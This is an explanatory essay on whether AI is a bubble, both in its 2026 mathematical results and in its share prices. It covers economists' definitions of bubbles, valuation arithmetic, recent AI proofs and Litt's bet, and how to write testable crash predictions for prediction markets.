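# Is AI progress, in mathematics and in the markets, a bubble? How to write predictions that can be tested, and how to judge them

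## What it means to call something a bubble

Most economists use "bubble" to mean a price well above what an asset's future income can justify, whether the asset is a share, a house or a tulip bulb. According to *Why Bubbles Occur* (2025), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the word became popular around 1720, when shares in the French Mississippi Company and the British South Sea Company rose about tenfold within months and then lost 70% to 90% of their peak value.

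By September 2026 headlines commonly used the word "bubble" about artificial intelligence, as in CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?* The economist Paul Krugman (2026) wrote in *Pop! Goes the Bubble* on 23 November that AI-related shares were plunging and that he thought they were a bubble, though he was less sure than he had been about American housing twenty years earlier. Krugman meant share prices. Others mean technology companies' spending on data centres, and some apply the word to AI's results in mathematics, which nobody buys or sells. Economists also lack a widely accepted definition, and Robert Shiller (2014) suspects in his Nobel lecture, *Speculative Asset Prices*, that part of their disagreement over whether bubbles exist is illusory for that reason.

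### Price and fundamental value

A share is a part of a company, and its price is what the most recent buyer paid. The price times the number of shares is the company's market value. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026) gives a market value of about $4.49 trillion in March 2026 for Nvidia, which designs the chips that many AI systems run on. That figure is the latest price applied to every share, not a sum anyone paid, so a 10% fall in the price removes about $450 billion of market value even if only a few shares change hands.

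An asset's fundamental value is the present worth of all the income investors can expect it to produce. For a share, that income is mainly dividends, the cash a company pays to its owners. Money received later is worth less than money now. An investor who can earn 8% a year elsewhere will pay only about $3.70 today for $4 in a year's time, because $3.70 invested at 8% grows to about $4. Economists call this conversion discounting and the 8% the required return, or discount rate.

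Take a share that will pay $4 next year, with dividends growing by 4% every year after that. The second payment, $4.16, is worth $3.57 today, the third is worth $3.43, and each later one is worth a little less again. The endless series adds up to $100. A standard formula gives the sum directly:

$$F = \frac{D}{r - g}$$

Here *F* is fundamental value, *D* next year's dividend, *r* the required return and *g* the growth rate. With *D* = 4, *r* = 8% and *g* = 4%, *F* = 4 / (0.08 − 0.04) = 100. If investors come to expect growth of 6% instead, *F* doubles to 4 / (0.08 − 0.06) = 200.

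Nearly all of the extra $100 comes from dividends paid after the tenth year. The first ten years of dividends contribute $31 to the value at 4% growth and $34 at 6%, and even the tenth-year dividends differ by only about a dollar. The doubling also depends on the faster growth lasting forever. If dividends grow at 6% through the tenth year and at 4% from then on, the justified price is only about $115. Lowering the required return *r* from 8% to 6%, with growth still at 4%, also doubles the justified price to $200.

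### Definitions in use

Economists have mostly settled on defining a bubble as a price above fundamental value, and *Why Bubbles Occur* gives the reasons. The definition covers any asset that is too expensive, whether or not its price ever surged or later collapsed. To test for a bubble, an analyst has to forecast the asset's income, discount it and compare the result with the price, which is hard and may be impossible. The fundamental value of a house, for instance, depends on what tenants will pay for that location in 20, 50 or 100 years. The article defends the definition on the grounds that economists already reason usefully about other quantities they cannot observe, such as the output an economy would produce if all prices adjusted freely.

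An asset can cost more than its fundamental value because buyers hope to sell it for even more. Its price is then *P* = *F* + *B*, where *F* is the fundamental value and *B* is the bubble. If buyers require a return of 8% a year on the whole price, *F* provides its share through dividends and growth. *B* pays no dividends, so it must grow by 8% a year. Economists call this a rational bubble, a term from *Bubbles, Rational Expectations and Financial Markets* (Blanchard and Watson, 1982), because each buyer knows that the price exceeds the value and has a sound reason to pay it anyway. *Bubbles* (Brunnermeier, 2008) sets out the case in which *B* may burst. If *B* has a 10% chance of vanishing each year, and nobody can say in advance which year that will be, it must grow by 20% in every year it survives (1.08 / 0.9 = 1.2) to keep the average gain at 8%.

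Some investors do behave this way. Brunnermeier notes that Hoares Bank traded South Sea shares at a profit in 1719–20 while giving many signs that it thought them overvalued. But if all buyers are rational and share the same information, this kind of bubble cannot form in an asset with a known last trading day. Nobody would overpay on that day, so nobody would overpay the day before, and so on back to the start. Giglio and colleagues used this in 2016 to test for such bubbles in Britain and Singapore, by comparing homes owned outright with similar homes on leases with hundreds of years to run. Because the leases end, a bubble of this kind could raise the price only of the homes owned outright. Yet the two sold for the same price, even in the boom of the mid-2000s. That is good evidence against this kind of bubble in those housing markets. It is weaker evidence against overpricing in general,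 because buyers who disagree with one another can each expect to sell to somebody more optimistic, even if the asset has an end date.

Statisticians have also defined a bubble by its growth pattern. Sarkar and Wells look for stretches of self-reinforcing growth, in which a higher price tends to bring a larger rise in the next period, whereas an ordinary price moves at random. The test is appealing because it requires only past prices and no forecast of income.

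Eugene Fama, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics with Shiller and Lars Peter Hansen, doubts that the word "bubble" is useful. In his Nobel lecture, *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing* (2013), he took people who talk of bubbles to mean an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". This definition is demanding, but it can be tested by collecting strong price increases and checking whether strong declines followed reliably enough to be predicted. Fama concluded that there is no reliable evidence that price declines are predictable, a claim that Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017) later tested on American industries in *Bubbles for Fama*. Engsted (2014), in *Fama on bubbles*, objects that such evidence cannot rule out a rational bubble. He is right as a matter of logic, because the *B* that grows by 20% until it vanishes is overpricing without a predictable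 decline.

Shiller defines a bubble as a kind of social epidemic, in which news of rising prices excites investors, their enthusiasm passes from person to person along with stories that seem to justify the rise, and newcomers buy partly out of envy. Testing for a bubble in this sense would require data on who is buying, what they believe and what they read, as well as data on prices. Shiller also denies that a bubble has to burst once and for all. The booms that ended in 1929, 2000 and 2007 all resumed within a few years.

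In everyday speech a bubble is a boom followed by a crash. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger defined it similarly in *Manias, Panics, and Crashes* (1978), as a rapid and unsustainable price rise that eventually implodes. Everything in that definition except "unsustainable" is easy to observe once an analyst fixes some numbers. A run-up is a large, fast price rise over a stated period. A drawdown is the percentage fall from the highest price reached so far, and a crash is a drawdown past a stated size within a stated time, for example 40% within two years. "Unsustainable" is an interpretation, since a price may rise because one event raised demand and fall because an unrelated event lowered it, as *Why Bubbles Occur* points out.

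### The joint-hypothesis problem

Suppose the share in the example trades at $200. An analyst who expects 4% growth and requires an 8% return will call it a bubble, because the price is twice the value those assumptions give. A colleague who also requires 8% but expects 6% growth will call the price fair, and so will someone who expects 4% growth but thinks investors now accept a 6% return. You can't tell from the price which of them is right, and ten years of dividends would hardly help.

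Anyone who calls a share's price wrong is therefore making two claims, that the market has mispriced the share and that their own model of the right price is correct. If the price and the model disagree, either claim may be false. Fama named this the joint-hypothesis problem. In Walker's interview *Eugene Fama*, he says, "You need a model that tells you how prices get formed." Nobody can test whether the market is efficient without such a model, and the test is only as good as the model. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) applies the point to AI. A share that looks expensive may be mispriced, or the analyst may have left out future lines of business or misjudged the risk.

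Engsted reasoned that expected dividends across a whole market do not plausibly show self-reinforcing growth, so a price that does would be strong evidence of a rational bubble. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample. A technology that spreads through the economy raises dividend growth for some years, and then the effect fades. When investors see this coming, the justified price itself shows self-reinforcing growth for a while, without a bubble. Investors in the basic version of the model know the whole course of the technology's effect in advance, which real investors do not, so the result shows that a false alarm is possible but not how often real markets produce one.

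### How rational investors can produce a boom and a bust

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) presents a model in which prices rise and fall like a bubble even though nobody makes a mistake. At first, a few small companies try a new technology whose effect on productivity is uncertain. The risk is specific to those companies, so investors can dilute it by holding many other shares, and they demand little extra return. Good news about the technology raises the small companies' share prices, but it also makes the whole economy more likely to adopt the technology. Its failures would then hurt everyone together, and investors cannot dilute that risk. They demand a higher return, which lowers the justified price, and late in the process this effect outweighs the good news and prices fall.

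Hindsight partly explains why some episodes look like bubbles. Historians study the technologies that succeeded, whereas investors at the time did not know which ones would. Pástor and Veronesi describe the resulting bubbles as observable afterwards but unpredictable beforehand. They cite the spread of the internet as evidence. Between 1997 and 2002, the volatility of the technology-heavy NASDAQ index tripled, and its beta, which measures how strongly it moves with the whole market, doubled. They found a similar pattern in American railroad shares around 1857.

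Later evidence casts serious doubt on this mechanism. In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, Gutierrez and Ready (2026) reran the model with its original code. With the original settings, share prices fall only in a simplified version where the economy makes one all-or-nothing adoption decision on a preset date. When adoption can happen at any time, prices rise steadily. Gutierrez and Ready could reproduce the bubble only with settings they consider implausible. The theory also requires prices to fall while profits are still improving, but in the dot-com crash of 2000–2002 profits collapsed along with prices. In the AI boom, from October 2022 to the end of 2025, share prices and profitability rose together.

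Gutierrez and Ready do not refute a simpler argument that Pástor and Veronesi made in 2006: uncertainty about growth by itself raises the justified price. If investors in the $4 share think 4% and 6% growth equally likely and pay the average of the two values, the price is $150, whereas a certain 5% would justify only $133. If they instead think 6% growth has an 80% chance, they will pay $180. Should growth then turn out to be 4%, the price will drop to $100. This 44% fall is a crash by the 40% standard, even though every investor had priced the share correctly on the information available.

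So a crash alone does not prove that the earlier price was irrational, and the plunge that Krugman described in November 2026 cannot by itself show that AI shares had been a bubble. A technology's usefulness does not prove that its shares were worth the price, either. Brunnermeier reports that an index of internet shares lost more than 75% between its peak in March 2000 and the end of that year. Search, online shopping and cloud computing later became central to the economy, but Wang and Chen observe that many internet companies of the late 1990s had been dramatically overvalued relative to the cash they eventually earned. In the worked example, somebody who pays $200 for a share overpays by $85, because even with ten years of faster growth the share is worth only $115.

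### What makes a prediction falsifiable

Someone who says "AI is a bubble" commits to very little. If share prices crash, they can say they were right, and if prices keep rising, they can say the bubble is still growing. "AI will justify its valuation in the end" has the same problem, because it sets no deadline. A falsifiable prediction names an observation that would count against it and a date by which people could make that observation.

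A claim that something is a bubble needs a deadline, because without one no outcome can count against the forecaster. Greenwood and colleagues counted a crash only if it came within two years of the run-up, so that nobody could call a bubble in 1996, as Shiller did, and claim vindication from a crash in 2000. Any deadline will misclassify some cases. Theirs, as they accept, misses an industry that loses 20% a year for four years, because it never falls 40% within two years.

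Evidence can also count against a claim without disproving it, since a single hit or miss may be luck. In WABE's *What's A Bubble?*, a radio report, Fama says he would be convinced if Shiller could predict the next ten bubbles, and Shiller replies that he probably could if he lived long enough. Even without such a record, a forecaster can make predictions that other people can check. "AI shares will crash" has no date or measure. A forecaster could instead write "This named index will close at least 40% below its highest close on some day before 31 December 2028", which anyone with a list of closing prices will be able to check.

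## Separate the claim about mathematics from the claim about markets

Theorems have no price, so "AI progress in mathematics is a bubble" needs another reading. Four are possible:

1. The results are wrong or trivial.
2. The results are sound, but the pace will collapse.
3. Success in mathematics will not carry over to paid work.
4. Investors have paid for a carry-over that will not come.

You can accept any one of these claims and reject the rest, but critics often treat them as one. Gambhir (2026), a theoretical physicist, joked in *Why are we even doing all this?* that OpenAI had burned a rainforest to compile hundreds of obscure facts that might be true, that nobody can understand, and that raise hype for a share listing. The joke combines doubts about whether the results are true, whether they are useful, and why OpenAI published them. Each doubt has to be judged on different evidence.

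### Are the results wrong or trivial?

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced that an AI model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture concerns rules that use polynomials to turn one set of numbers into another. According to the conjecture, if such a rule passes a calculus test (its Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere), another polynomial rule can reverse it. A counterexample passes the test but sends two different inputs to the same output, so nothing can reverse it. Finding one was very hard, but The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* points out that any mathematician can check it by hand. Mathematicians had verified it by the next morning, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*.

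Results on more famous problems followed. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Its AI agents built on earlier human work, and Quanta Magazine names the mathematician Diego Córdoba as a main source. On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a proof, written with heavy use of AI, that needs no outside force. In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that the time needed to solve a basic logic puzzle called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. Many proofs that other problems are hard had relied on this assumption. Also on 20 November, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), Alpöge and internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859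 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

Both Navier–Stokes proofs and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis have computer-checked versions. A computer-checked proof gives the statement and every step of the argument in a formal language, usually Lean, and a small program accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. If the program accepts every step, the conclusion follows from the assumptions, no matter how long the proof is or who or what wrote it.

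The program cannot check whether the formal statement matches the original problem. If somebody types a condition that no number satisfies, such as "for every even number that is above 2 and below 2", the program will accept a proof of an empty claim. A specialist has to compare the two, but that takes much less time than reading the proof.

OpenAI's release of 6 October is a better place to look for errors because it was large, covering 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have solved 63% of them fully and special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs came with 42% of the results. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, so fewer than 5% had needed any correction and fewer than 1% had failed outright. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in research at this level. People may find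 more errors as they read the papers, but there is very little support for the claim that the results are mostly wrong.

Whether AI's results are trivial is harder to test, because mathematicians disagree about what matters. The fairest method is to rank problems by how much attention people pay them, regardless of who solves them. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than the total from 1992 to 2025, when the best year had four. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. That share matters because finding a counterexample can be a matter of search. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, called the Jacobian result amazing but noted that a counterexample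 is not a grand theory.

The more serious doubts are about the value of the results. In *A beginning for mathematics*, an essay on his website, the University of Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt (2026) argues that proving theorems cannot be the goal of mathematics, since a computer could start from the axioms and generate theorems forever. He thinks the point is for people to understand good mathematics and to train others who do. Bessis makes a related point from experience in *The fall of the theorem economy*. The hard part of his best idea was sensing that a certain theorem ought to exist and finding concepts that made it easy to state, after which the rest followed more or less by itself.

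AI-written proofs give these critics some evidence. In August Alpöge also announced that the six-dimensional sphere has what geometers call a complex structure, with a paper of nearly 100 pages that Claude had helped write. The Stanford geometer Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that the paper was very poorly written. A group called the Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's October release because mathematicians had not asked for the work. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejects that objection in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). He knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he expects that people who understood the ideas in them would do new things with them, some useful.

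Other mathematicians admire the results themselves. In a signed comment in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer calls two of the solutions deeply creative. They used his own technique on problems he had thought could not be further apart. His reaction is strong evidence against calling these solutions "trivial", since he knew the technique and had not seen that it applied.

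### Will the pace collapse?

djbinder's count suggests an obvious forecast, which is that another 32 famous problems will fall in the next six months. That would require AI to speed up. If 32 of 100 problems fell in half a year, each had about a 32% chance of falling in that time. Statisticians call this a hazard, the chance that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. Apply the same hazard to the 68 problems left and about 22 should fall in the next six months (0.32 × 68 = 21.8). After that come 15 and then 10. A chart of these counts would show a drop of two-thirds in eighteen months, although AI had become no worse at mathematics.

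The drop could be steeper still, because problems differ in difficulty and the easier ones tend to be solved first. Suppose 40 of the 100 problems suited AI well and each had a 70% chance of being solved within six months, while the other 60 each had a one-in-fifteen chance. The expected count for the first half-year is 28 + 4 = 32. That leaves 12 of the easier problems and 56 hard ones, so the expected count for the next half-year is about 8 + 4 = 12. The count could therefore fall from 32 to 12 with no change in what AI can do. Better models would raise the count, and nobody can separate the two effects from one list.

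The supply of public problems may also shrink. Willison (2026) quotes the prominent mathematician Terence Tao as saying that people are now mining good open problems in a "non-renewable fashion". Tao also fears that researchers will stop sharing promising directions, because a rumour is enough to set off a large AI effort on the same problem. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, compares a published list of open problems to a bullseye painted on a field. Litt says some mathematicians believe that AI companies will move on from mathematics next year. If they did, the count would drop for budget reasons.

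Counts can mislead in the other direction too. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" on the mathematician Thomas Bloom's website of problems posed by Paul Erdős, but Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that some had been solved years earlier. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), a list that AI models rank by importance, labels 243 of its 500 entries as open with subcases solved, so the total depends heavily on whether partial solutions count. It is also hard to decide when to credit AI with a solution. Until September, the research group Epoch AI did so for its own problem list only if the AI had worked alone. It then changed the rule because people were increasingly solving problems by steering AI.

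Success rates are similarly hard to compare. OpenAI's model solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%, and Leech and colleagues contrast this with a rate of 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. We can't infer the pace of progress from the difference unless the two sets of problems were equally hard.

A forecaster who expects a collapse therefore needs a fixed list, a rule for partial solutions, and a threshold too low for depletion alone to reach. The period should also be longer than six months. One of the mathematicians behind Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* expects each new model to bring a batch of solutions, with long quiet stretches in between, and a short window might fall entirely within one. Over a full year, a steady 32% hazard would resolve about 37 of the 68 remaining problems, and the example with easier and harder problems would give about 18. Fewer than 10 would be hard to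 explain by depletion, although that could still be up to twice the best year before AI.

### Litt's bet

Litt has already made a dated prediction about the pace. In March 2025 he bet Tamay Besiroglu, an AI entrepreneur, that AI would not be able to produce number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, by March 2030. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, Besiroglu put up $250 and Litt agreed to pay $750 if he lost. At those odds Litt would break even if he won three times out of four, so the bet made sense for him only if he thought AI had less than a 25% chance of succeeding.

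Besiroglu (2025) published the terms on Manifold, a prediction site, under the title *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*. They included the following:

- The standard was the quality of papers that the *Annals* published in 2025.
- The AI had to do the research by itself, without detailed mathematical guidance.
- It could use at most $100,000 of computing per paper, without adjustment for inflation.
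- It generally had to show that it could do this repeatedly, though a single exceptional feat, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis on its own, would be enough.
- Litt would judge the outcome, and he intended to favour Besiroglu if the case was unclear.

In July 2025, after AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, Litt wrote that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was obviously not clearly on the horizon (reproduced in Willison, 2025). By February 2026 he expected to lose his bet and wrote that he had not been "correctly calibrated" about what existing models could do (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, 2026). He conceded the bet in early August, and the Riemann hypothesis was resolved in November, sixteen months after his remark.

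He conceded before anything had met the terms. No AI-written paper had appeared in the *Annals*, and he told Be Giant that he expected one very soon. His concession is therefore a forecast, though a telling one, since he gave up $750 with more than three years left. The bet was mostly well designed, with a deadline, a cost limit and a named judge, who reduced his conflict of interest by promising to lean towards his opponent. Its weak point was the word "capable", because people could disagree about how much help an AI had. One trader on Manifold was reluctant to bet against AI for that reason, fearing that a company would claim success while people quietly guided the work.

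In September 2026 Litt wrote on his website that he expected the trend in AI mathematics to continue for another year. He gave no measure of the trend, so this forecast will be much harder to judge than his bet. His essay *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026) describes a future in which AI is superhuman at mathematics and mathematical progress stalls anyway. He presents it as a future to avoid and says it is not a prediction.

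Litt also told Be Giant that he had wrongly assumed a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. By August 2026 the models were doing excellent work in what he called a fairly small sliver of mathematics. If skill carries over so unevenly within one subject, you cannot assume that it will carry over to accounting or film editing.

### Why mathematics may be a poor guide to paid work

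Many mathematical answers take much more work to find than to check. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. With 300 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A proof checker can pick out any successful attempt, and people can ignore the rest.

Suppose the task is to design a kitchen or write a marketing plan, for which no such checker exists. About three of 300 drafts will be good, but a client who picks one at random still has a 1% chance of getting a good one. If a reviewer approves every good draft and mistakenly approves one bad draft in twenty, about 18 drafts pass, and only three of them are good.

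A high failure rate matters less in mathematics than in paid work. OpenAI's October release was a landmark even though the model left more than 90% of the problems it tried unsolved. Each result used computing worth very roughly $100 to $1,000, by Leech and colleagues' estimate, so failures cost little. A freelancer who delivered good work on only 9% of jobs would soon have no clients. Being able to check proofs easily probably helps in training as well, since a developer can reward a model for a correct proof more reliably than for a good marketing plan.

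On the other side, Litt argued in July 2025 that AI faced largely the same obstacles in mathematical research as in many jobs, such as long-term planning and consistency. AI has since overcome enough of them to resolve famous problems, which is some reason to expect progress elsewhere. But he also listed unclear rewards, an obstacle that is smallest where a computer can check the answer.

The best direct evidence is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced in a paper of the same name. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and evaluators decide whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Two other leading models, Anthropic's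 Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each scored about 21%.

This rise is strong evidence against the claim that AI's gains stop at mathematics, because a proof checker can't judge freelance projects. It does not show that mathematical skill caused the gains in freelance work, since both may come from more general improvements. The best agent still falls short of the professional on nearly three projects in five. A freelance project with a written brief is also easier to hand over to an AI than a job that depends on colleagues, customers and years of context.

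### Three predictions, and the price they leave open

Someone who thinks that AI mathematics is a bubble could write these three predictions, all with a deadline of 2 December 2027, a year after djbinder's count.

**The results are wrong.** "By the deadline, at least 38 of the 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 will have been withdrawn by OpenAI or refuted in published work by other mathematicians." That is just over 10%. A proof that somebody repairs counts as correct. Four days after the release, the total was three. Errors can go unnoticed if nobody reads the papers, so a stricter version would have paid specialists check 40 results drawn at random.

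**The pace will collapse.** "Fewer than 10 of the 68 problems that remained open in djbinder's top 100 on 2 December 2026 will have a full proof or disproof by the deadline." The forecaster copies the 68 names into the prediction. Solutions by people, AI or both count, but special cases do not. A solution must have either a computer-checked proof whose statement a specialist has compared with the original, or public endorsement from two specialists who work for neither the solver nor an AI company. Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* adds a useful rule, which is to date each solution by the day its proof appeared and leave the question open long enough for experts to settle disputes.

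**Success in mathematics will not carry over to paid work.** "By the deadline, no published result will show an AI agent matching or beating the professional on 60% or more of the projects that the Remote Labor Index used in November 2026." The score rose by about 39 points in the thirteen months to November 2026, so staying below 60% would mean gaining less than half as much in the following year. The forecaster should cancel this prediction if the pace in mathematics collapses, because there would be little further success to carry over. An agent that reaches 60% would refute the prediction, but it would show only that AI can do the work, and testing whether clients pay for it requires revenue data.

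None of these outcomes can show whether investors have paid too much. Suppose the $200 share from the earlier example belongs to an AI company. At an 8% required return, that price is fair only if dividends grow 6% a year forever. AI could keep solving famous problems and agents could take on most freelance work, but buyers will still have overpaid if dividend growth slows after ten years. If AI stopped producing theorems but the company earned enough from customer service and software to keep dividends growing at 6%, $200 would be a fair price.

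The companies earn almost nothing from the theorems, which they publish for free. The theorems matter to investors mainly as signs of what else the models can do, and even a general-purpose skill does not guarantee profit. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. If rivals can do the same work at the same time, competition may lower prices, so that most of the benefit goes to customers.

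Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2026) links the Riemann announcement to a coming share sale. A company may well time its announcements to please investors, but that does not make a proof false. Even if the proof is correct, the shares may not be worth their price. The plunge that Krugman described came within days of the Riemann proof.

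## Write a price prediction that can turn out false

Most people who call AI a bubble expect share prices to crash. Someone predicting a crash has to settle which shares count, which price to measure from, how far the shares must fall, how long the fall must last, the deadline, where the prices come from, and who decides doubtful cases.

Several people have already published questions of this kind. Manifold, where users bet play money, has *AI bubble pops in 2026?*, *Will the AI bubble pop by X date?* and *Will the AI bubble pop before 2028?*. Polymarket, where users bet real money, has *AI bubble burst by...?*, which had drawn about $2.9 million of trading by August 2026. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the current AI bubble burst before the next midterm elections* (2025) is a draft question for a site, run by the research organisation RAND, that pools people's probability estimates.

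| Question | What must fall | How far, and how fast | Deadline | Role of the press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, 2026 | Seven large companies, or the Nasdaq-100 index | 20% for the companies or 15% for the index, within three months | End of 2026 | Must blame the index's fall on an AI bubble |
| Manifold, X date | A fund that holds the seven companies | 35% within ten trading days | Ten dates up to March 2028 | None |
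| Manifold, before 2028 | Three major AI companies, or private AI funding | 30% for three months, or two quarters of lower funding | End of 2027 | Three outlets must call it an AI crash |
| Polymarket | Any three of six conditions | 40% or 50% for shares | End of 2026 | Back-up source |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | "Nvidia, Anthropic, etc." | 30%, no period stated | November 2026 | None |

### Which shares, and how to weight them

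The seven companies in Manifold's 2026 question are Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Apple and Tesla, which investors call the Magnificent Seven. The rules don't define a 20% fall "in" seven companies. It could apply to each company, to their average or to their combined market value, and these can differ widely. Roytburg (2026), in *The Iran war turned Mag 7 stocks into dip-buying bait*, reported in late March that Microsoft was about 32% below its peak, Meta 25% and Alphabet 15%. A Bloomberg index of all seven had dropped just over 10% by the middle of that month.

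Weighting matters just as much. A basket might hold one company worth $4 trillion and four worth $250 billion each. If the four small ones lose 60% and the large one doesn't change, the basket falls 12% when weighted by market value and 48% when weighted equally. If only the large one halves, the value-weighted basket falls 40% and the equally weighted one 10%. A forecaster who expects weaker AI companies to collapse should weight equally, and one who thinks Nvidia is the bubble should weight by value.

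"Any one of these companies" is a much looser condition than a fall in their average, because single shares swing more than baskets do. Polymarket's question includes such a clause. To resolve YES, it needs three of these six conditions:

- Nvidia closes 50% below its all-time high.
- SOXX, a fund of chip companies' shares, closes 40% below its all-time high.
- OpenAI or Anthropic declares bankruptcy.
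- Another company acquires OpenAI.
- The price of renting an H100, an older Nvidia AI chip, stays at $1.00 or lower for five days.
- One of five suppliers (TSMC, ASML, Broadcom, Arista or Super Micro) closes 50% below its all-time high.

The share price of Super Micro, which makes servers, was already down well over half from its March 2024 peak when the question opened in November 2025. If that drop counts, only two more conditions had to be met. It may not count, because the rules refer to events that "have occurred within 90 days of this market's specified timeframe", which could mean a period around the deadline or a limit on how far apart the three events can be.

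The list is also narrower than it looks. Nvidia, the chip fund and the suppliers would probably fall together, so a crash in chip shares could satisfy three conditions at once. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta could each lose 60% without meeting any. Two of the other conditions could even result from success, because a buyer might pay a very high price for OpenAI, and rents for old chips fall when better ones arrive.

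RAND's draft has a simpler fault. It names Anthropic, which was a private company when the draft was written, so its shares had no daily price. A private company's valuation changes when it sells new shares, and in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* (2025) one bettor worried that Anthropic's executives would never accept a lower valuation unless they had to, like homeowners who refuse to sell in a downturn. The "etc." in the same clause also lets a forecaster choose the companies after seeing which ones fell.

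### The peak and the size of the fall

A forecaster can measure a fall from the price on the day of writing, from a past record, or from the highest price reached before the fall, even if that high comes after the prediction. The Nasdaq-100, an index of 100 large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, stood at 30,928 in early October 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026). APA's *US-Börsen mit deutlichen Abschlägen am Freitag* (2026) reported that it had dropped to 26,895 by 4 December. A 40% fall from the October level would take the index to 18,557, which is 31% below the December level. A 40% fall from the December level would take it to 16,137.

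Measuring a fall from the highest price so far is the loosest choice because the threshold rises with the price. If a sceptic calls a basket a bubble at 100, and it climbs to 180 and then drops to 108, it has fallen 40% from its peak but is still 8% above its price when the sceptic made the call.

A simple model shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a basket's price wanders at random, with no bubble and no tendency to rise or fall, and a yearly volatility of 30%. The chance that it drops by at least a fraction *d* from its starting price at some time within *T* years is

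$$P = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(1-d)}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}\right)$$

where *σ* is the volatility and *Φ* gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. For a 40% fall within one year, ln(0.6) is −0.51, and dividing by 0.3 gives −1.70. About 4.4% of a bell curve lies below that, so *P* is about 9%. A similar formula covers falls from the highest price so far.

| Size of fall | From the starting price, within one year | From the highest price so far, within one year | From the highest price so far, within two years |
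|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 59% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 20% | 46% | 86% | 99% |
| 30% | 23% | 47% | 78% |
| 40% | 9% | 18% | 46% |
| 50% | 2% | 4% | 20% |

The real chances differ because share prices usually drift upwards, which makes all these falls less likely, while sudden jumps make the largest ones more likely than a bell curve implies. Closing prices also miss some brief dips. The chances also depend on the basket, because a broad index is less volatile. At a yearly volatility of 20%, the chance of a 40% fall within two years drops from 46% to 14%.

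Still, the table shows why thresholds of 15% and 20% are weak evidence of a bubble, since a volatile basket will often meet them by chance. The investment analyst Jim Bianco ranked the drop in AI shares at the end of October 2026 as only the seventh-largest sell-off in two years, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *AI stocks just logged their 7th-worst two-year selloff* (2026). AI shares had set a record on 6 October, so they had recovered from the earlier sell-offs.

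A 40% threshold avoids most of these false alarms and matches Greenwood and colleagues' definition of a crash, but it will miss a bubble that deflates by 35%.

### How long the fall must last, and the deadline

The first proposed threshold for Manifold's X-date question was a 20% fall within a short period. A commenter objected that a basket could then drop 20% in a week, gain 120% the next year and still count as a popped bubble. The question's creator raised the threshold to 35% within ten trading days. That requires a very fast fall, averaging 4.2% a day. A fund that lost 1% every day for 70 trading days would halve in price without falling more than 10% in any ten days.

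The commenter was still not satisfied and suggested replacing the speed limit with a requirement that the price stay down. It would have to fall 40% below any peak and recover no more than half of the loss within a year. The commenter pointed out that the Nasdaq halved from 2000 and took about 15 years to recover fully. The author replied that "popping" means a quick, large fall and that the whole life of a bubble was a different subject. That is a fair reading of the metaphor, but people who call AI a bubble usually think that buyers are overpaying, and a price that returns to its old level within months gives that view little support.

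Requiring a price fall to last for a set time makes the prediction less likely to come true and delays the answer. The requirement also needs a precise definition, since "sustained", the word in Manifold's 2026 question, could mean two days or the full three months. The before-2028 question requires a fall of 30% "for at least 3 consecutive months". Read literally, this means that a single day with the shares down only 29% restarts the count. Using an average over several weeks avoids that problem.

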